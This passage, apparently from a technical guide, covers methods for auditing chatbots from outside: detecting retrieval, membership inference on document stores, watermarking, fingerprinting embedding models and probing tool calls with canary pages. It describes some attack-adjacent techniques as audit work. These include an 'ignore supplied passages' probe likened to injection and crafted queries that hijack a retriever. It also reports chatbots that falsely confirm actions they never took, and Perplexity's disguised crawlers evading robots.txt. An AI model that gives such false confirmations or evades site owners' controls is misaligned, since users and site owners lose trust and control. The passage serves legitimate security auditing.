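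Questions about the whole collection can help separate the two methods. *Towards Global Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes four types: counting, finding extremes, sorting, and listing the top few items. An ordinary retriever returns only the passages that look most relevant, so the model doesn't receive the rest. *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (2026) gives the example of asking how many papers in a collection apply to law. A plain RAG system got the count wrong because one relevant passage was worded too differently from the question and ranked too low.

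The furniture shop's owner could add 40 separate product sheets, 23 of which name Rotterdam as the warehouse. The tester first asks about individual lamps, then how many lamps ship from Rotterdam. If the chatbot gets the individual lamps right but counts only five, it probably retrieves about five passages at a time. A count of 23 suggests the model had all the sheets.

The count needs a control, because models also miscount text they have in full. The tester should paste all 40 sheets into the bare model's prompt and check that it gets the right count, 23. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), Llama-3.1-405B answered 70.5% of such questions correctly with 32,000 tokens of documents, but only 26.6% with 128,000. Some retrieval systems also count fairly well. In a very small comparison in *Beyond Top-K* (2026), retrieval by embeddings answered none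 of five such questions, while a system that searched for literal strings answered three.

If the API reports token counts, they provide a further check, because pasted documents add the same number of tokens to every question, while retrieved passages usually vary in length from question to question.

The table shows which rival explanations a positive result rules out.

| Positive result | Training data | Fine-tuning | Pasted documents | Web search |
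|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct citation of a public source | No | No | No | No |
| Public fact newer than the model's release | Yes | Only if very recent | No | No |
| Fact found only in the operator's documents | Very likely | No | No | Yes |
| Answer follows each change to a private document | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Canary in a private document | Yes | Yes, if it appears within hours | No | Yes |
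| Individual facts right, but count far too low | No | No | Yes, if the bare model can count the pasted sheets | No |

The last two probes work best together, since each covers explanations that the other leaves open.

### How RAG-ID works

Often the tester can't add documents and doesn't know what the store contains. Jiang and colleagues developed RAG-ID, a set of six methods for testers with three different levels of knowledge. At the first level, the tester knows the correct answers to her questions. At the second, she doesn't need the correct answers but can see the probabilities that the model assigned to its tokens, which some APIs report. At the third, she has only the text of the replies.

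The first-level method, **correctness**, classifies an assistant as using retrieval if it answers correctly. On HotpotQA, a public set of questions that each require two or more facts, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 25.08% correctly without retrieval and 42.31% with it, so a correct answer was only about 1.7 times as likely with retrieval as without it. For GPT-4o the figures were 43.48% and 42.54%, so a correct answer was no evidence of retrieval.

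**Token probabilities.** At each position in the reply, the API returns the 20 highest token probabilities. The method averages each rank across the reply and passes the 20 averages to a small neural network trained on replies with and without retrieval. Retrieved passages tend to raise or lower the model's confidence. GPT-3.5-Turbo's confidence rose on two question sets and fell on the third.

The other four methods need only the reply text. **Perplexity** measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-2, an old and freely available model, to score the replies. They expected higher scores when the assistant used retrieval, because the wording then depends partly on outside text.

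**Embedding similarity** compares the assistant's reply with the bare model's reply to the same question. An embedding model $E$ turns both replies into vectors, and the method measures the angle between them:

$$\text{retrieval if}\quad \cos\big(E(R), E(R')\big) = \frac{\langle E(R), E(R')\rangle}{\lVert E(R)\rVert\,\lVert E(R')\rVert} < \lambda$$

Here $R$ is the assistant's reply, $R'$ is the bare model's reply, and $\lambda$ is a threshold. Two replies with the same meaning score close to 1. For GPT-3.5-Turbo on HotpotQA, the average score was 0.92 without retrieval and 0.53 with it. Jiang and colleagues used practice data to choose the $\lambda$ with the greatest difference between the detection rate and the false positive rate.

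The tester sends each question twice, once as it is and once with **a request to ignore any supplied passages** and answer only from what the model already knows. A large change in the reply suggests that the model had been given passages. A guardrail may block the request because it resembles an injection attack, so it's sensible to leave this method until last.

Adding **text that disturbs the retriever** also requires sending each question twice, the second time with irrelevant words at the start, such as a line attributing the question to a famous executive. The model should still process it as the same question, but the added words shift the question's vector, so the retriever may select different passages.

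All six methods can use a majority vote. The tester sends $m$ different questions, applies the method to each reply, and accepts the more common verdict:

$$\hat{A} = 1 \quad\text{if}\quad \sum_{d=1}^{m} A_d > \frac{m}{2}$$

The indicator $A_d$ is 1 if the method detects retrieval on question $d$ and 0 otherwise. The default is ten questions, so the tester should decide in advance how to handle a five-five split. Using ten questions instead of one improved accuracy by up to 19.41 percentage points, but using 20 added little more.

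The correctness method sometimes works better with a threshold below a majority. If the answers were independent, GPT-3.5-Turbo with retrieval would get six or more of ten HotpotQA questions right only 21% of the time, so requiring a majority would miss most such assistants. Requiring at least four correct answers would detect 67% of them, but it would also wrongly flag 23% of assistants without retrieval.

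### What RAG-ID found

Jiang and colleagues tested six models on three public question sets, which makes 18 combinations. They built each assistant twice, with and without retrieval, so someone guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. They kept the two prompts as similar as possible. This table gives the accuracies when the tester knew both the model and the database.

| Method | Accuracy |
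|---|---|
| Correctness | Better than guessing (50%) |
| Token probabilities | Above 60%; above 70% in 10 of 18 combinations |
| Perplexity | 50.00% to 92.07% |
| Embedding similarity | Above 90%, often close to 100% |
| Request to ignore context | 50.00% to 91.32% |
| Text that disturbs the retriever | 50.00% to 88.86% |

Several methods failed on particular models. Asking the model to ignore context worked no better than chance on Mistral-7B, and perplexity worked no better than chance on GPT-4o for two of the three question sets. The text meant to disturb the retriever sometimes disturbed the model too. On one question set, it changed GPT-3.5-Turbo's replies almost entirely even without retrieval, so comparing replies was of little use for detecting retrieval.

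Combining the three weakest text-only methods by majority vote had mixed results. For LLaMA-2-7B on HotpotQA, accuracy rose to 97.67%, from 92.07% for the best single method. For Mistral-7B, it was 56.72%, well below the 83.36% for perplexity alone, because the other two methods did little better than chance and outvoted it.

The embedding method also worked across different retrieval designs. Replacing the retriever changed accuracy by less than one percentage point for most models. Accuracy stayed between 93.75% and 99.07% on two designs that search repeatedly while the model works out its answer.

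**Unknown model, unknown database.** A real tester may know neither the model nor the database. If she knows the model but not the database, she can set the threshold using other databases. The embedding method was then above 95% accurate in 17 of 18 combinations, and 85.22% accurate in the remaining one. If she knows the database but not the model, she has to compare the reply with those of several other models and use the highest similarity:

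$$\max_{\alpha}\, \cos\big(E(R), E(R'_\alpha)\big) < \hat{\lambda}$$

Here $R'_\alpha$ is the reply of substitute model $\alpha$. Accuracy fell to between 45.54% and 76.04%.

The model matters more than the database because the model's reply is the baseline for the comparison. Two models often word an answer differently, or disagree about it, even if neither uses retrieval, so a low similarity may reflect the difference between the models instead of the presence of documents. The database affects only where the threshold should be, and a threshold from one database worked well on another. Identifying the model is difficult in practice, since in Siposova's tests even the best-known identification tool named the exact model for only about half of the ordinary agents.

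With both unknown, accuracy ranged from 55.87% to 99.19%. It averaged 81% over the 18 combinations, compared with 61% when the tester knew the database. Jiang and colleagues suggest that more varied questions helped the tester do better despite having less information. The prompt in their retrieval systems may be another reason. The model was prompted to say "I don't know" if it couldn't find the answer, and that reply is easy to tell apart from a bare model's attempt at an answer. When the database was unknown, the questions came from other datasets, so the retriever probably often found nothing relevant. If this explanation is right, the method will be less accurate on assistants that fall back on general knowledge.

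A tester can use the same effect for a quick check by asking an easy general question that the operator's documents don't cover. An assistant that can't answer it may be restricted to retrieved passages. But the shop's chatbot might also decline because its system prompt limits it to furniture, so the question should be on a subject the assistant is allowed to discuss.

### How much a positive result should change the tester's mind

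An additional experiment on GPT-5, with both the model and database unknown, provides the most relevant figures for current assistants. Accuracy was 81.32% on HotpotQA, 83.40% on Natural Questions (real search queries with answers from Wikipedia) and 73.78% on MS-MARCO (search queries with passages from the web).

If the method makes both kinds of error equally often, an accuracy of 81.32% gives a likelihood ratio of

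$$\frac{0.8132}{1 - 0.8132} \approx 4.4$$

A tester who starts with a 30% estimate of the chance of retrieval has prior odds of 0.43 to 1. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 4.4 gives odds of about 1.9 to 1, or a 65% chance. With the lowest GPT-5 accuracy, 73.78%, the ratio is 2.8 and the chance is 55%. Both ratios already account for the ten-question vote, so the tester can't multiply by the ratio again for each question.

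The likelihood ratio depends heavily on the assumption of equal errors. A method that detects 99% of assistants with retrieval and wrongly flags 36% of those without it also has an accuracy of about 81%, but its likelihood ratio is only 2.7. A method that detects 64% and wrongly flags 1.4% has the same accuracy and a ratio of about 46. Anyone using RAG-ID should therefore measure both rates on their own controls.

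The appendix gives detection rates at a 20% false positive rate for a tester who knows the model and the database. The embedding method's detection rate was about 99% or higher in 16 of 18 combinations, but only 83.93% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 29.30% for GPT-4o, both on HotpotQA. The GPT-4o figure corresponds to a likelihood ratio of just 1.5, which is hard to reconcile with accuracy above 90% in the main experiment unless the appendix counts single questions instead of votes.

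### How far the results apply

The newest model in the main experiments was an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was almost two years old when the paper appeared in July 2026. Accuracy on GPT-5 was lower than the best results on the older models, but still well above chance. Two of the three databases used documents from Wikipedia, and the base models had probably been trained on much of it. Retrieval from a company's private documents might be easier to detect, since the base model can't produce the same answers without them.

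The task was also easier because the researchers asked for short answers and set the temperature, which controls the randomness of replies, to 0.1. Two replies from the same bare model were therefore nearly identical, and any difference was easy to notice. Most chat products don't let the tester control the temperature, and their replies are longer and more varied.

The most important limitation for a stack tester is that Jiang and colleagues compared retrieval only with a bare model, not with a fine-tuned model or one that had whole documents in its prompt. Either of these could also make the replies differ from the bare model's, so a positive result from the embedding method suggests that something has added information but doesn't show that it was a retriever. Only the method that disturbs the retriever with irrelevant words tests retrieval more directly, because those words shouldn't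 change which pasted documents the model can see. However, that method was among the least accurate.

The researchers built all the retrieval systems themselves, using official APIs for the GPT models and their own hardware for the open ones. They did not test a live commercial assistant in either the main experiments or the appendix. Accuracy is therefore likely to be lower on a chatbot with an unknown system prompt, guardrails and other tools.

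Operators can also interfere with some methods. Jiang and colleagues tried two defences against the token-probability method. Label smoothing, which makes a model less confident in its top choices, cut the method's accuracy by more than 20%. Temperature scaling, which adjusts all the probabilities together, had almost no effect. They didn't test defences against the embedding method, which measures a difference that an operator can't easily hide without making retrieval less useful.

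A canary is therefore preferable when the owner can plant one, with the counting test used to check for pasted documents. RAG-ID is more useful for initial screening, or when the tester cannot change the documents. It can also give some indication of which database and model the assistant uses. With 20 questions, it identified which of three databases an assistant used in 66.91% of cases, against 33.33% for guessing, and which of six models in 36.04%, against 16.67%. To find out whether the store contains a particular document, the tester needs a membership test, such as the exam-style questions in *E-MIA* (2026).

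## Finding out which documents and which retriever are in use

Once a tester is fairly sure that an assistant retrieves documents, she can try to find out what is in the store and how the software picks passages from it. With RAG-ID, she can only guess roughly which of a few known databases the assistant uses. With membership inference, she tries to find out whether a document she already has, $d^*$, is in the store $\mathcal{D}$.

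A newspaper might use such a test to check whether a chatbot's operator has copied its articles. Operators can use it to check that a deletion worked. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on retrieval systems, describes a 2024 case in which Microsoft 365 Copilot exposed content from a supposedly deleted confidential document.

### Comparing replies with the document

Some of the first tests, from 2024, were based on similarity. S²MIA, for example, sends the assistant the first half of a document and measures how closely the wording of the reply matches the original. If the document is in the store, the retriever should find it and the model should repeat some of its text.

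But a model can write something similar to a document it has never seen, especially on a common subject. According to the survey, later researchers concluded that similarity doesn't directly show membership, and used a second retrieval system as a reference to correct for this.

Two other early tests are RAG-MIA, which asks the assistant outright whether a passage is in its context, and Liu and colleagues' masking test, which hides some of the document's words and counts how many the assistant can fill in. Filters can easily recognise such queries. *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Naseh, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, when asked to separate ordinary questions from attempts to probe the context, flagged 62.6% of S²MIA's queries, 92.8% of the masking test's and all of RAG-MIA's. A tester shouldn't count a blocked query as a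 wrong answer, because a block gives no information about the document.

### Questions that need the document

Naseh and colleagues' own test uses 30 ordinary yes/no questions and has three steps:

1. A language model reads the document and writes a short description of its subject, along with 30 questions about its details. Each query contains the description, which helps the retriever find the document, and one question.
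2. A second model answers the questions with the document in front of it, which produces an answer key.
3. The tester sends the queries to the assistant and compares its answers with the key.

For the furniture shop's internal repair manual, a query might say that the customer is asking about brass floor lamps, and then ask whether the dimmer needs a 2-amp fuse. The score is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\mathbb{I}[r_i = g_i] - \lambda\,\mathbb{I}[r_i = \text{UNK}]\big)$$

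Here $n$ is the number of questions, $r_i$ is the assistant's answer, $g_i$ is the answer in the key, and UNK stands for "I don't know". The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Naseh and colleagues include the penalty $\lambda$ because they consider "I don't know" stronger evidence of absence than a wrong answer. With $\lambda = 1$ and 30 questions, an assistant that gives 27 correct answers and one UNK scores 26/30, or 0.87. An assistant that gives 12 correct answers and 14 UNKs scores −0.07. To set the threshold between present and absent, the tester scores similar documents she knows are not in the store.

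Naseh and colleagues tried the test on three collections of scientific and medical documents with four models. Its AUC was between 0.927 and 0.995, compared with 0.680 to 0.825 for S²MIA. At a 1% false positive rate, it detected between 25.9% and 90.9% of the documents in the store. Even at the lowest detection rate, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 26, which would raise a tester's belief that a document is in the store from 30% to 92%. A negative result would lower that belief only from 30% to 24%.

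An auditor who screens many documents will still get a lot of false alarms. The test costs less than two cents per document, so she might try 1,000. If only ten are in the store, a 1% false positive rate would produce about ten false alarms. At a detection rate of 52%, which the test reached in one of the harder settings, she would find about five of the ten real ones. About two thirds of the documents she flagged would not be in the store.

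False positives happen when the store contains a similar document or when the model can answer the questions without the document. The tester can reduce the second problem by asking the bare model the questions first and dropping those it answers correctly. Misses happen when the software garbles the question before searching, or when the model fails to use the right passage. The document must also be long and specific enough to supply 30 distinct questions.

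### Exam-style tests

A yes/no question is easy to guess. *E-MIA*, from May 2026, instead sets an exam of 28 questions, seven each of fill-in-the-blank, single-choice, multiple-choice and true/false. The questions ask about details that are hard to guess but easy to mark, such as numbers, technical terms, exact definitions, section numbers and conditions. The exam score is a weighted sum of the accuracies for the four types:

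$$S = 31.2\,A_{\text{blank}} + 21.4\,A_{\text{single}} + 30.0\,A_{\text{multiple}} + 17.4\,A_{\text{true/false}}$$

A score of at least 62.2 out of 100 counts as a positive. If the choice questions have four options and each multiple-choice question has two correct answers, blind guessing would score about 19.

The exam detected 81.7% to 99.8% of the documents in the store at a false positive rate of 0.5%. In the same trials, Naseh and colleagues' test detected at most about half. The researchers were again comparing their own method with rivals, and the models were fairly small, with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Each trial included 1,000 documents that were not in the store, so a rate of 0.5% is only five false positives, and the exact figure is uncertain.

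**Query rewriting.** Many systems rephrase a user's question before searching, and the two teams disagree about how much harm this does. Naseh and colleagues found that it reduced the share of their questions that retrieved the right document by at most 3.7 percentage points. *E-MIA* repeated the test with its own rewriting step and reports that the share fell by 11.5 points and accuracy dropped from 98.2% to 80.1%. The exam's accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. The effect probably depends on how the software rewrites questions, so a tester should measure it on a copy of the actual system if possible.

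**Number of passages.** Naseh and colleagues' test became less accurate as the system retrieved more passages per question, possibly because the model handles long inputs less well. The exam remained accurate with up to 20 passages.

Researchers have begun to apply membership tests to other kinds of store. *ImageAuditor* (2026) tests whether a store contains a particular image and reached an AUC above 0.80 with four queries.

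Defenders can also run these tests on their own systems. *Only Pay What You Must Spend* (2026) uses Naseh and colleagues' test to evaluate a defence based on differential privacy, which limits how much any single document can affect the replies. If the defence works, the AUC should be close to 0.5. Making the assistant less accurate would also lower the AUC but defeat the purpose of retrieval.

### Watermarks and what Ward guarantees

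Question-based tests are less reliable when several documents contain the same facts, as news reports often do. The shop's chatbot could pass an exam on one newspaper's article because it had retrieved a rival's report of the same event. Naseh and colleagues removed near-duplicates from their test collections, and *E-MIA* removed duplicates, so the tests may produce more false positives on real document collections.

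*Ward* (Jovanović, Staab and colleagues, 2024) measured this problem with invented news articles in groups of four. The articles in each group had different authors but shared most of their facts. A simple test that asked one question per document worked perfectly when the store held at most one article from each group. When the store held overlapping articles and the system used a real retriever, the test reported the owner's documents as present in every trial where they were absent.

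Ward tests for traces of a document's wording rather than its facts. Before publishing, the data owner has a language model paraphrase each document with a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words. As the model writes each token, a secret rule marks a quarter of its vocabulary as "green", and the model is slightly more likely to choose a green token. Readers don't notice the pattern, but a chatbot that retrieves the paraphrased text tends to reuse some of its wording.

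The owner then asks the chatbot a question about each document and counts the green tokens in all the replies together:

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}$$

Here $G$ is the number of green tokens, $T$ is the total number of tokens and $\gamma$ is the green share of the vocabulary, 0.25. Ward reports the documents as present if $z$ is at least 4. Pooling replies makes a very weak trace detectable. A single reply of 400 tokens would need about 135 green ones, or 34%, instead of the expected 100, but a hundred such replies would need only 10,347 out of 40,000, or 25.9%.

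If the documents are not in the store, a $z$ of 4 or more should occur by chance about three times in 100,000. This guarantee covers only false accusations and doesn't limit how often Ward misses documents that are present. Ward tests the owner's collection as a whole, so a positive result doesn't identify which articles the operator used. The signal is weaker if the operator copied only some of them.

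The guarantee also requires the store to be the only way the watermark can reach the replies. Jovanović and colleagues found that false positives rose sharply when they wrote the questions from the watermarked versions, so the owner has to write them from the originals. The researchers also count repeated word sequences only once, because the formula assumes independent tokens. The owner should test with web search switched off, because the chatbot could otherwise read the published article on the web.

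Ward made no errors in the main trials, which used GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1, and needed at most 80 queries to reach full accuracy. A positive result is strong evidence that the owner's wording reached the chatbot, but it doesn't show how the operator obtained it. Ward can't detect copies that someone took before the owner added the watermark.

### Why similar retrievers disagree

Knowing which embedding model selects the passages lets an auditor check whether a supplier uses the model it promised. It also helps attackers, who often need to know the model to plant false documents that the system will retrieve.

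*The TellTail of Embeddings* (October 2026) identifies the embedding model by comparing the passages it retrieves with those that candidate models retrieve. Most embedding models rank the same passage first when it is plainly the best answer. Their rankings differ more when many passages are almost equally relevant, because a small difference in how two models place texts can change which passages come first.

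Suppose the shop's chatbot lists three sources under each reply, in no particular order. The tester asks three questions about sale lamps, collects all the passages the chatbot shows, and has two candidate retrievers search that collection with the same questions. The letters stand for passages.

| Question | Chatbot | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long do I have to return a sale lamp? | a, b, c | a, b, c | a, b, d |
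| Can I exchange a sale lamp? | b, d, e | b, d, e | b, d, e |
| Who pays to send a sale lamp back? | a, c, f | a, c, f | c, e, f |

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2024) compares retrievers with the Jaccard overlap, the number of passages two lists share divided by the number of different passages in both lists together:

$$J(C, C') = \frac{|C \cap C'|}{|C \cup C'|}$$

Candidate 1 has an overlap of 1 on every question. Candidate 2 shares two of four passages on the first and third questions, so its overlaps are 0.5, 1 and 0.5, with an average of 0.67. TellTail counts only exact matches, so Candidate 1 scores three out of three and Candidate 2 scores one out of three. If the tester had asked only the second question, she couldn't have told the candidates apart. If she had also seen the order in which the passages were ranked, that question might have been enough.

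The tester should also send each question twice to see whether the chatbot's list of documents changes between runs. *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (2025) uses the same overlap measure to check whether repeated runs of one system return the same documents. If the chatbot's lists do change, a tester who requires exact matches will reject the right candidate.

### Three interfaces

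TellTail tested 53 embedding models, deploying each in turn. The simulated tester had access to only 19 of them. The method succeeded if it correctly named any of those 19 models when deployed, or answered "unknown" for any of the other 34.

| What the tester sees | Queries | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Full ranking of passages | 20 | 100% |
| Top three passages, unordered | 400 | 94.3% (50 of 53) |
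| Only the written answer | 190 | 92.5% (49 of 53) |

A tester who always answered "unknown" would be right 64% of the time, so these figures are less impressive than they look. With the full ranking, 20 ordinary questions were enough, and the tester needed only the first two passages for each. With unordered results, 20 unrelated questions never did better than 58%, even with 50 passages per question. Twenty questions about Harry Potter reached 69.8% with three passages and about 95% with five. On a smaller collection of medical texts, where most passages are related anyway, the tester always succeeded with questions on a single topic and three passages for each. This supports the explanation that closely related passages bring out the differences.

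The two lower rows of the table used queries built for one candidate retriever at a time. Such a query begins with an ordinary question, for example about George Washington, and adds odd wording that one embedding model places close to an unrelated subject, such as Harry Potter. If the chatbot's answer is about Harry Potter, its retriever is probably the one the query was built for. On average, 90.4 of the top 100 passages were about Harry Potter when the query was used with the retriever it was built for, compared with 3.8 with other retrievers.

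A query that works on every retriever can't show which one is in use. In trials that tried to retrieve a particular passage, one version of the queries put it in the top three results 99.4% of the time on the intended retriever and 56.2% of the time on others, a likelihood ratio of only 1.8. A more selective version had rates of 91.4% and 3.0%, a ratio of about 30, so its success is much stronger evidence that the intended retriever is in use, even though it succeeds less often.

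The answer-only test requires the tester to know a subject that the store covers. Its odd wording can also look suspicious to a guardrail.

### The "unknown" verdict

TellTail identifies a model only if exactly one candidate passes the threshold. If several pass, it gives no verdict, and if none pass, it returns "unknown". Without this last option, the method would always pick the closest candidate, even if the real retriever was not on the list. In the lamp example, a tester who had only Candidate 2 might accept its average overlap of 0.67 as a match, but TellTail would return "unknown".

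TellTail can still mistake a model outside the candidate list for one on it. It repeatedly identified nomic-v1 as nomic-v1.5, a closely related version. In the answer-only test, nomic-v1 got the maximum score on the queries for nomic-v1.5, so any threshold that accepted nomic-v1.5 would also accept nomic-v1. A supplier that promised the newer version but ran the older one would therefore pass the check. An auditor should include every version of the promised model among the candidates, and report only the model family if she can't tell the versions apart.

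An "unknown" verdict can also be wrong. TellTail tested systems that rely mainly on embeddings, but some systems combine embeddings with keyword search. *SciRet* (2026) compared the top ten results of an embedding model with those of BM25, a standard keyword method, and found an average Jaccard overlap of 0.213. A system that merges the two lists may therefore match none of the candidates, even if its embedding model is among them.

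### A complete retrieval system

TellTail also tested a more realistic setup, running OpenWebUI, a popular program for chatting with documents, locally with a Harry Potter novel and several computer science textbooks. Using only the written answers, it was right for 44 of the 53 retrievers (83.0%). It correctly named 16 of the 19 candidates but mistook six outside models for candidates, so six of the 22 names it gave were wrong. Some of these false matches may have occurred because the documents covered only two subjects, so any wording that pulled the search away from computer science could only pull it towards Harry Potter.

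OpenWebUI split the documents into 1,000-character chunks that overlapped by 100 characters. The researchers aimed their queries at the average of ten passages from the novel and built them without using those chunks, so the test didn't depend on where the software cut the text.

Adding a reranker, a second model that reorders the retriever's results, had almost no effect. The reranker chose three of the top 100. Often all 100 were already about Harry Potter, so any three would give the same result.

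**Query rewriting** did the most damage. Without it, 96.3% of the queries brought up only Harry Potter passages in the top three on the intended retriever. With it, 84.2% did, and the figure would probably have been lower if the researchers had not first asked the assistant to search for the exact text of the next message. When they shortened the queries by keeping only half of the added wording, the figure fell to 35.3%.

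Defenders can use query rewriting to make identification harder, but an identification rate of 83.0% is too high to treat the retriever's identity as a secret. TellTail recommends defending against the attacks that this knowledge makes possible. An auditor should ask the owner whether rewriting is on before interpreting an "unknown" result, because rewriting did the most harm to the queries for the three candidates that TellTail missed.

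## Testing whether the assistant calls tools

Retrieval only adds text to the model's input, so a tester sees its effects in the reply. A tool call makes other software do something, and sometimes the tester can observe the result outside the conversation. This is the strongest evidence of a tool. The next strongest is an answer that a model practically can't produce by writing text alone, such as the hash of a new random string. Current or private facts are weaker evidence because they can reach the model in other ways. The weakest evidence is the assistant's own statement that it has searched, calculated or changed something.

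### A page at an address nobody else knows

The tester puts a page on her own server, at an address that ends in a long random string, and doesn't link to it from anywhere. She puts a canary in the page's text, then asks the assistant to read the page and report the product code on it. The server logs each visit's time, IP address and user agent, a line of text the visiting software sends to identify itself.

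If the log records a visit within seconds of the request and the reply contains the canary, the assistant can almost certainly fetch pages. A visit is weaker evidence if the reply lacks the canary, because other software may have made the visit.

Link previews are the most likely alternative explanation for a request to the page. Willison (2024) describes how Slack and Discord fetch any address that someone pastes into a chat, to show a title and picture. PromptArmor, a security company, notes that a preview makes the same type of network request as a click. A chatbot that works through Slack could therefore seem to have visited a page when Slack did. Security software that opens links to check them for malware can have the same effect.

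As a control, the tester can post a second new web address in a channel of the same chat system that doesn't include the assistant. A visit to that address must come from a preview or a scanner. She should also put the canary well down the page, because a preview usually shows only the title, a short description and a picture. If the visitor's IP address is her own, her browser made the request.

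Search crawlers find pages through links, so they shouldn't find the random address. But they can find a new domain in public records and visit its home page, so the random string should come after the domain name. Leaving the page up for a day before the test will show whether anything visits it unprompted.

The user agent can show why a visitor came. OpenAI uses ChatGPT-User for visits that follow from a user's request, OAI-SearchBot to collect pages for search, GPTBot to collect possible training material, and OAI-AdsBot to check pages submitted as advertisements. Anthropic uses Claude-User when Claude visits a website to answer someone's question, and Claude-Agent for browsers that Anthropic hosts for Claude to work in.

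Anyone can send a false user agent, so the tester should also check the IP address. OpenAI publishes the address ranges for each of its agents. According to PPC Land's *Anthropic clarifies what its three web crawlers do*, Anthropic doesn't publish its ranges because it uses its service providers' public addresses. A visit from a chatbot on a company's website may come from the company's own server or a search service, so the user agent and address may not identify the model's developer. In that case, the tester has to rely on the timing and the canary.

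### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) describes a test of this kind on a commercial product. Customers of Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, had complained that the AI search engine Perplexity could still read their sites after they blocked its crawlers. Cloudflare bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed. It gave each domain a robots.txt file that forbade automated visitors to read any of the site. When Cloudflare asked Perplexity about the domains, Perplexity gave detailed answers about their content.

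Cloudflare reports that sites received visits from Perplexity's declared user agent and, when they blocked it, from one that looked like Chrome on a Mac. The disguised agent used IP addresses outside Perplexity's published ranges and switched between networks. When Cloudflare blocked it too, Perplexity's answers became less specific, which suggests that the detail had come from the disguised visits.

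Cloudflare sells protection against such crawlers, and it identified the disguised one partly with machine learning that outsiders can't check. A tester can link a visit to the assistant more directly by using a different web address for each question. A visitor that looks like an ordinary browser may still come from the assistant.

In the same test, by contrast, ChatGPT requested robots.txt, found that the file forbade access, and stopped. OpenAI now warns in its documentation that robots.txt rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User. A tester should still permit access in the file, and treat a request for robots.txt from an assistant's agent as evidence that the assistant tried to read the page.

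### When the page gets no visit

An assistant with a working fetch tool may still not visit the page. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* explains that Claude fetches a page when a message gives its address or names a specific document, but answers general questions without fetching. Claude also can't construct addresses itself. Under the rule quoted in Willison (2025), it can fetch only addresses that have already appeared in a user's message, in the results of tools on the developer's side, or in earlier search and fetch results. The tester must therefore type the complete address. If she asks Claude to add a random string to a shorter one, the test will fail even though the tool works.

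OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a check that particularly affects new web addresses. Before an agent automatically loads an address, the software checks whether an independent index of the public web already contains that exact address. If not, the agent may try another site, or the user may see a warning and have to decide whether to open the link. This defends against attacks that hide a user's private data in a web address. Similar checks cover OpenAI's Atlas browser and Deep Research.

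A warning of this kind is evidence that the assistant can open links, and the tester can agree to let it open her page. If she gets no warning and no visit, she can use a page on her site that has been public for months and change the canary just before the test. Crawlers also visit such pages, so she has to rely more on the timing, the user agent and the new canary to tell whether the assistant opened it.

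Reusing an address can hide a tool call, because the tool may read a stored copy of the page and leave no new entry in the server's log. Classmethod's *The story about how Claude's Web Fetch tool* describes a case in which Claude repeatedly gave outdated limits from Slack's documentation, most likely because the tool had stored an old copy. A new address for each trial is therefore better with Claude, but testing ChatGPT may require an old public address.

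Services protecting the tester's own server can also block the assistant's visit. OpenAI warns advertisers that services such as Cloudflare and Akamai sometimes misidentify its crawlers as attackers and return a "403 Forbidden" error. The service may reject the visit before it reaches the server, so the tester should check the service's log too.

### Calculations, live values and private records

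To test for code execution, the tester can generate a random string, calculate its hash herself and ask the assistant for the first eight characters of that hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a string of fixed length, and changing one letter changes the result completely. A guess would be right about once in 4.3 billion tries. The random string must be new because the hashes of common words are on the web and may be in the training data.

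A model that reasons at length could in principle compute a SHA-256 hash by writing out the steps, so the tester should give the same task to the bare model with all tools off. If the bare model fails and the assistant succeeds, some other software did the calculation. That software may be a general code interpreter or a tool that only computes hashes.

A refusal is weak evidence that the tool is missing, because many chatbots reject unrelated tasks. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examines chatbots that website owners add with ready-made plugins. Of the system prompts obtained from live chatbots, 97% contained instructions to reject questions outside the chatbot's scope. A furniture shop's chatbot might still accept a long calculation if it is about an order. Models can do some arithmetic without tools, so the control with the bare model matters even more for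 such a question.

To test for access to live data, a tester can ask twice, an hour apart, for a value that changes often and is hard to guess, such as an exchange rate to four decimal places. She then compares each answer with the real rate at that moment. The current date or time is a poor choice because operators often put it in the system prompt.

The website's own prices are also a poor choice, because a chatbot may be able to quote this morning's price without calling a tool. Of the 17 plugins that Kaya and colleagues examined, 15 can copy text from the website's pages into the chatbot's documents, often on a schedule, and some insert the page the visitor is viewing directly into the model's input. The copied text can include material from strangers. In a sample of 100 shop websites, 13 had chatbots that repeated details from customer reviews.

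A record in a test account can show whether the assistant has access to private data. The owner of the furniture shop places a test order with a random eight-digit delivery code. After the conversation has started, the owner changes the code, and the tester asks for it. The owner changes the code because the shop's software might load a customer's orders into the model's input at login. If the chatbot gives the new code, something read the record after the conversation began.

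The tester asks the same question from a second test account, which should not have access to the order. If the chatbot gives the code to that account, the shop has a data leak. The probe doesn't show whether the model requested the lookup or the shop's software runs one for every message. The tester may be able to tell from the database log, since automatic lookups would also appear after messages unrelated to orders.

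### Tools that change things

*Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tools that return information from action tools, which send emails, update calendars or place orders. The tests so far concern the first kind. Testing an action tool triggers the action, so the tester should use only the agreed test copy, with invented orders, no real payments and no outgoing email.

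In the test copy, she asks the chatbot to cancel a test order and then checks the order record, because a model can say it has cancelled an order without calling a tool. She repeats the request with the cancellation tool turned off. If the chatbot still claims success, she knows its confirmations are unreliable.

Even a harmless question can trigger an action. Kaya and colleagues found a tool on live websites that sends staff a Slack message whenever a visitor mentions a topic the owner has chosen, which could be "purchase". The tester can't know these topics in advance, so the owner should tell staff which account the test messages will come from.

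### What browser traffic revealed

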